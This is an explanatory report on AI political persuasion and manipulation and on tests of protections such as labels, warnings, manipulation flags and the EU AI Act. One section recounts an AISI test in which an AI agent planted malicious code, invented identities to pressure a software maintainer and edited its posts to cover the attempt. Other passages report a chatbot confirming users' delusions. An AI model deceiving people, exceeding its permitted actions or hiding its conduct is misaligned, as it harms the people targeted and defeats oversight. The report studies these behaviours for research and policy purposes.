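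These examples may conflict less than they seem to. Almost nobody had written about the Denver race, so a single page could fill the gap, whereas thousands of pages describe a candidate for governor. If that is the explanation, planted content should work best on obscure candidates, local measures and breaking news. Voters also know least about those subjects and may be most inclined to ask a chatbot about them. Haines and Dewey Square both help campaigns with their presence in AI answers, so they have some interest in making that presence seem important.

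Deliberate falsehoods are harder to measure. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026), the rating firm NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots returned false claims in response to 35% of its news prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. This shows that chatbots repeat false claims, but not how many of those claims were planted for them to find, as the Pravda network seems to do. A researcher could test planting by publishing a harmless invented fact on a few websites and checking how soon chatbots repeat it. The result would depend on how much genuine information the chatbots could find on the subject.

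Chatbots can also change while they are being audited. In early February 2026, partway through tests by the States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* project, Google's AI began replacing written answers with lists of links, especially for questions about elections. Such a change could suddenly undo months of work by someone trying to get a sentence into those answers.

### An agent that invented people

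AISI's *Incident Report* explains how an AI agent created several false identities and used them to pressure a real person during a July 2026 test of AI models' hacking skills. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone.

AISI had given the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5, a difficult security puzzle and access to the internet. The agent tried to solve the puzzle by adding malicious code to a public software project. Any change to such a project needs approval from a maintainer, a volunteer or employee who looks after it. The agent researched the maintainers, then used its invented identities to urge one of them to accept the code. When someone questioned the change in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

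The attempt failed, but the case is important because the deception arose as a means to an unrelated goal, unlike in the experiments on manipulation. The agent used the same basic method as an influence operation on social media.

The conditions were unusual. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and had not told the agent to avoid the open internet or to leave people alone. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the puzzle within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs without that fault. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that its targets were real.

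The maintainer's refusal is a small piece of evidence that people are vigilant, but maintainers expect bad code, can inspect it, and have a strong reason to reject it. Someone reading enthusiastic comments about a ballot measure has less reason to be suspicious and may be unable to check whether the commenters are real people.

AISI identified 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs (8%). The runs show that a model can deceive people unprompted, but they give almost no evidence of how often one would do so while booking a flight or answering a question about taxes. Most of the actions belonged to one connected series of events, and some later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The runs also tested only one kind of task, under conditions that the public doesn't have.

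### Users drawn into delusion

Sharma and colleagues cite reports that link long conversations with chatbots to delusional beliefs and harm. They found similar patterns in their own data. Some users came to believe that relatives, colleagues or officials were conspiring against them, and Claude treated ordinary events as proof. Others believed they had a divine identity or a special mission, and Claude confirmed it. Claude rarely questioned these beliefs or suggested talking to a professional.

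In one group of about 50 conversations, users seemed to have adopted such beliefs and acted on them, for example by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. Some lost money or became isolated. Most still held the belief when the conversation ended. The sycophancy experiments showed that an agreeable chatbot can make people more certain they are right, and these conversations suggest that vulnerable people can become certain enough to act in ways that harm them.

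Even a detailed transcript can't establish that the chatbot caused the delusion. The person may already have been ill, and people who are becoming ill may turn to a chatbot more often because nobody else will listen for so long. In that case, the chatbot could have deepened the belief, sped up a crisis or merely recorded what was already happening. Without a chatbot, the person might have found the same encouragement in an online forum.

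Counting published cases can't show whether chatbots cause psychotic illness. Suppose one person in 5,000 develops such an illness in a given year, and ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are typical of the population. About 240,000 of them would become ill that year even if chatbots had no effect, and many would have discussed their beliefs with a chatbot. A hundred published cases are therefore compatible with chatbots causing no additional illness, but also with thousands of further cases that nobody has reported. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to compare rates of illness among similar people who use chatbots to different degrees, or before and after a company makes its chatbot less agreeable.

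## Tests of protections

Telling people that an AI wrote a message or runs a chatbot has barely changed how much it persuades them. Telling them that the AI is meant to persuade them, or may be biased, has reduced its effect by roughly a quarter to a half, but warnings can also make accurate information less persuasive. Changing the AI system can also help, though its operator can usually undo the changes. European law and company policies mainly address deliberate manipulation, so they do little about unintended bias.

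### What people learn beforehand

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a short message, written by GPT-4o, about a policy such as paying salaries to college athletes. They told some people that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The study later appeared in *PNAS Nexus*.

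*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested disclosure in live conversations. In July 2026, each of 1,500 British adults discussed one of 60 policy proposals with a chatbot that argued for it. One group saw no label. A second group saw a card before the conversation and a banner during it, using the European Union's design for labelling AI content. The third group's card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and an order not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

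A brief lesson in AI literacy is a more general protection. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some participants a few sentences to read before a political conversation. These explained that LLMs can sound confident when they are wrong, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. The two experiments had 3,208 American participants, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

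*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested a partisan warning on 2,144 Americans. Each held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. They discussed it with a version of ChatGPT that argued for the economists' view. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest warning added a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party.

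| What people learned | Source | Change in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| An expert AI wrote the message | Gallegos and colleagues | +0.1 points (−1.7 to 2.0); the messages moved people 9.7 points on average |
| The chatbot is an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | +0.1 points (−2.0 to 2.1); without a label, people moved 12.6 points |
| The chatbot is an AI, and these are its instructions | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | −6.8 points (−9.2 to −4.4), about half |
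| LLMs can mislead and take sides | Orchinik and Rand | −48% (−60% to −37%) |
| ChatGPT is biased against your party (strongest warning) | DiGiuseppe and Robison | −28% (−40% to −16%) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, except for the chatbot label, which has a 90% interval. Both results for AI labels are precise enough to rule out a large effect.

Some earlier studies found that people think less of text labelled as AI-written. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged identical arguments less persuasive when an AI was the stated author. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports that labels make content seem less accurate but have limited broader effects. These findings are compatible with the table, because people can think less of a message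 and still change their minds. Gallegos and colleagues also described their AI as an expert, which may have offset some distrust. Even so, older people's views moved about 3 points less with the AI label than with the human one.

### Why the motive matters more than the source

The chatbot label failed partly because it gave people little new information. In every group, 98% to 99% of participants knew they had talked to an AI, and nearly 30% of those who saw no label later remembered seeing one. But this can't be the whole explanation. Among people who received a message with no stated author, only 31% thought an AI had written it, so the AI label would have given most readers new information, yet it still had no effect.

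Knowing who wrote an argument also tells a reader little about what it leaves out, whereas knowing the motive helps because someone who wants to win has a reason to omit the other side's best points. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the judge reasons correctly only by knowing how the prosecutor chose the test. People who saw the chatbot's instructions thought of more counterarguments and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They also wrote slightly more messages than people without a label, so they didn't resist simply by leaving the conversation.

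The evidence is less clear on how much people need to know about the motive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told all their participants that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy, so a hint of the motive was apparently not enough. Yet in one of Orchinik and Rand's experiments, the general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points, and a warning that also told people which side the AI would take reduced it by only slightly more, 3.5 points. Each estimate has a margin of error of more than 3 points.

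The card in the British experiment may also have worked partly because it revealed an order to hide the chatbot's aim. An honest campaign's disclosure would contain no such order, so it might reduce persuasion less.

The size of the literacy lesson's effect is also uncertain, more so than whether it helps. When Orchinik and Rand combined their results in points instead of percentages, the lesson reduced the shift by 2.1 points. The average shift without the lesson was 8.4 points, which suggests a reduction of only about a quarter. But some of that 8.4 may have been people giving less extreme answers the second time they were asked, which no lesson could prevent. If so, the lesson removed a larger share of the real persuasion.

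Warnings did not reduce the influence of slanted writing assistants in experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues. Perhaps a warning helps in a conversation because it prompts people to argue back, whereas someone accepting a suggested phrase has no one to argue with. Giving the same warning in both settings would test this.

Disclosure of intent also depends on the honesty of whoever runs the chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. They also think the disclosures may become less effective as people get used to them.

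### Warnings can weaken accurate information

The partisan warning made people less likely to accept a correction. DiGiuseppe and Robison had told ChatGPT to argue truthfully for the economists' consensus. Without a warning, 34% of people completely abandoned their initial belief, compared with 22% of those who saw the strongest warning. Warned participants wrote more and argued more, so they weren't just ignoring the chatbot. They were also less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions, and their general trust in AI chatbots fell slightly.

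A politician could issue this kind of warning about any chatbot, whether or not it was true, to keep supporters from accepting inconvenient facts. A neutral warning may do less damage. In the debunking experiments by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds didn't clearly weaken its effect. Orchinik and Rand's lesson didn't significantly reduce general trust in generative AI, but they tested it on political issues with reasonable arguments on both sides, not on matters of fact.

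Disclosure can also hurt campaigns with a good case. People who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A health agency that openly used a chatbot to promote vaccination might face the same reaction.

A better test would give the same warning before accurate and misleading arguments, then measure whether people end up closer to the truth. Some evidence of this kind comes from research that didn't involve chatbots. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments in which people learned about manipulative tactics before encountering them. Participants became better at telling reliable from unreliable content, without becoming more distrustful in general. Most of that research used posts and articles, which don't adapt to the reader as a chatbot does.

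### Flags during the conversation

A warning can also appear at the moment of manipulation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on subjects such as managing money, while the chatbot secretly steered them towards a harmful view. After the chatbot's third reply, about half of them saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, each manipulative reply carried a tag they could click to see the phrase and the tactic. People who saw these warnings moved 3.3 points towards the harmful view, 78% less than the 15.3 points for those who didn't.

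This is the largest reduction in any of these experiments, but it came from an unusually favourable set-up. The flags were based on a plan that the researchers made the manipulator write before each reply, which a real manipulator wouldn't share. When the researchers had another LLM look for the tactics from the text alone, it barely agreed with two human readers, scoring between 0.01 and 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two humans agreed only moderately with each other (0.35 to 0.49).

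The experiment also had no group with an honest chatbot, so it doesn't show how often false alarms would put people off good advice. The notice alone may have produced much of the effect, since it resembles the general warnings that worked elsewhere.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a browser tool that uses text alone to look for five behaviours, including flattery and favouring particular brands, and warns the user through an animated dog. In their experiment, 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot set up to steer them. People followed 72% of the steered recommendations without the tool and 54% when it gave brief warnings as the behaviour occurred. When people had to write a response to each warning, they followed 63%, which wasn't clearly different from either figure. Briefing people beforehand had no significant effect. With only about 30 people in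 each group, the experiment could easily have missed moderate benefits.

The warnings helped, but they did not make people better at identifying manipulation. Across all groups, 80% of participants flagged no manipulative replies. Participants flagged flattery in only 4% of cases, yet followed 77% of the recommendations that came with it.

### Safeguards in the system

Developers can also change what the AI does, so that users don't have to notice anything.

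**Requiring accurate claims.** When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but not at debunking them. The share of its claims for the theories that were false fell from 23% to 6%. In 15% of conversations it didn't argue for the theory at all, and where it did, it was about two-thirds as persuasive as usual. The instruction takes almost no effort to add, but whoever writes the chatbot's instructions can delete it, so it protects people only when the operator wants an honest assistant.

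**Refusing to promote falsehoods.** Developers can train this safeguard into a model. GPT-5.2, for example, usually argued against conspiracy theories when told to promote them. But a model may also refuse to argue for an unpopular claim that is true. An automated fact-check rated 2% of participants' theories as true, so a rule against promoting any conspiracy theory would sometimes suppress a correct one. Users can't easily remove this safeguard from a company's model, but they can choose another model. Someone with technical skill can also retrain a model to drop its safeguards, as the researchers did with GPT-4o. A rule against falsehoods also offers little protection in disputes over values.

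**Limiting length and speed.** When Hackenburg and colleagues made their AI's replies as short and slow as the debaters', it was no longer more persuasive than they were, but it still shifted people's views by almost 10 points. Few people would accept such delays when asking for a recipe, so a company would have to limit only political conversations, and someone would have to decide which conversations count as political. Shortening replies without slowing them might not be enough, since short replies persuaded at least as well as long ones in the debunking experiments. A campaign running its own model could ignore the limit.

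### What European law requires and forbids

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which became applicable on 2 August 2026, requires chatbot providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI. This kind of disclosure made no difference in the British experiment, but it may still be worth having, since people can reasonably want to know what they are talking to. In the United States, Congress considered two bills on labelling AI content in 2023 but passed neither, according to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*.

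Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing instead from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisements to name their sponsor and explain any use of personal data for targeting. The rules don't currently govern chatbots.

Article 5 bans some manipulation outright and has applied since February 2025. Its main ban on manipulative techniques covers an AI system only if several conditions hold together:

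- The system uses subliminal techniques, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
- Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- They make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a harmful way.

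A shopping assistant that secretly steers people into scams could plausibly meet all the law's conditions, while a chatbot that openly argues for a tax cut with accurate but one-sided facts probably wouldn't. The law is harder to apply to elections. If a covert assistant changes one vote in a hundred and that changes the result, each of those voters may still have suffered no significant harm. A regulator could argue that the harm falls on the public as a group, but would then have to show that the assistant caused it. Researchers struggle to measure effects of that size in real elections.

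The EU also has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign as a way to meet their duties under the Act. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four serious risks that developers of the most powerful models should assess. The others are cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how loosely a company can interpret this. It sets three capability tiers for each of the other risks but none for harmful manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release protects against influence operations better than testing models beforehand. That is partly reasonable, because the reach of an operation depends on how people use the model. But a company that monitors its customers for misuse won't necessarily find a slant in its own assistant.

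### Company thresholds

OpenAI no longer has a threshold for persuasion, but the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks, listed persuasion as one of four categories to track. The highest level for persuasion, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was content that could "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their own interest. No experiment on AI persuasion has shown an effect close to that level.

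In April 2025, the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dropped the persuasion category. OpenAI said it did so because persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. To be tracked, a risk must also be plausible, measurable and new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to repair.

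One critic told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's decision was a mistake given how persuasive LLMs were becoming, and wondered whether the company was putting revenue first. A safety researcher at another organisation told the magazine that OpenAI could reasonably deal with malicious persuasion through its terms of service, because the risk is vaguer than that of a chemical weapon and hard to test before release.

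The objection about testing looks weaker now, because experimenters can measure a model's persuasiveness quite precisely if they recruit enough people, although they can't measure how many people it will reach. The definition of severe harm is a stronger reason for leaving persuasion out, but it also excludes damage that builds up slowly. A permanent loss of the public's influence, which Kulveit and colleagues fear, would meet the condition that the harm be irreparable, but it might never cause a countable number of deaths.

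Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its safety framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, leading to additional harm on a severe scale. This commits the company to looking for the capability, but "severe scale" leaves it a good deal of discretion, and it can revise its framework, as OpenAI revised its own.

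### Which channels the protections reach

AI can influence people through open argument, slanted assistants, systems that rank or rewrite what others say, and hidden accounts. Most protections researchers have tested were designed for chatbot conversations.

| Protection | Channels it could reach | Unintended slant |
|---|---|---|
| AI label | All four, if the operator complies | No: a label doesn't reveal a tilt |
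| Disclosure of intent | Open argument; the others only if the operator admits an aim | No: there is no intent to disclose |
| General warning | Open argument; slanted assistants less reliably | Partly: people don't know what to correct |
| Flags during a conversation | Chatbots and assistants | Only the behaviours the tool looks for |
| Accuracy rules and refusals | All four, if the operator keeps them | False claims, but not selective facts |
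| Shorter, slower replies | Mainly open argument | No |
| Article 5 | All four, if every condition holds | Doubtful: the technique must usually be purposeful |
| EU code and company thresholds | Any channel that uses a covered model | Little: they concentrate on misuse |

Disclosure rules work least well against hidden accounts, because their operators depend on concealment and will ignore a duty to label. A model's refusals can at least inconvenience those operators, as in Italy, where fake accounts posted an AI's refusals instead of comments.

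A developer may be willing to correct unintended slant but not know that it exists. Röttger and colleagues made AI-assisted writing less extreme, and Tsirtsis and colleagues reduced Grok's bias on abortion, but both teams had to measure the slant first. Neither Article 5 nor the company thresholds clearly require a developer to measure slant.
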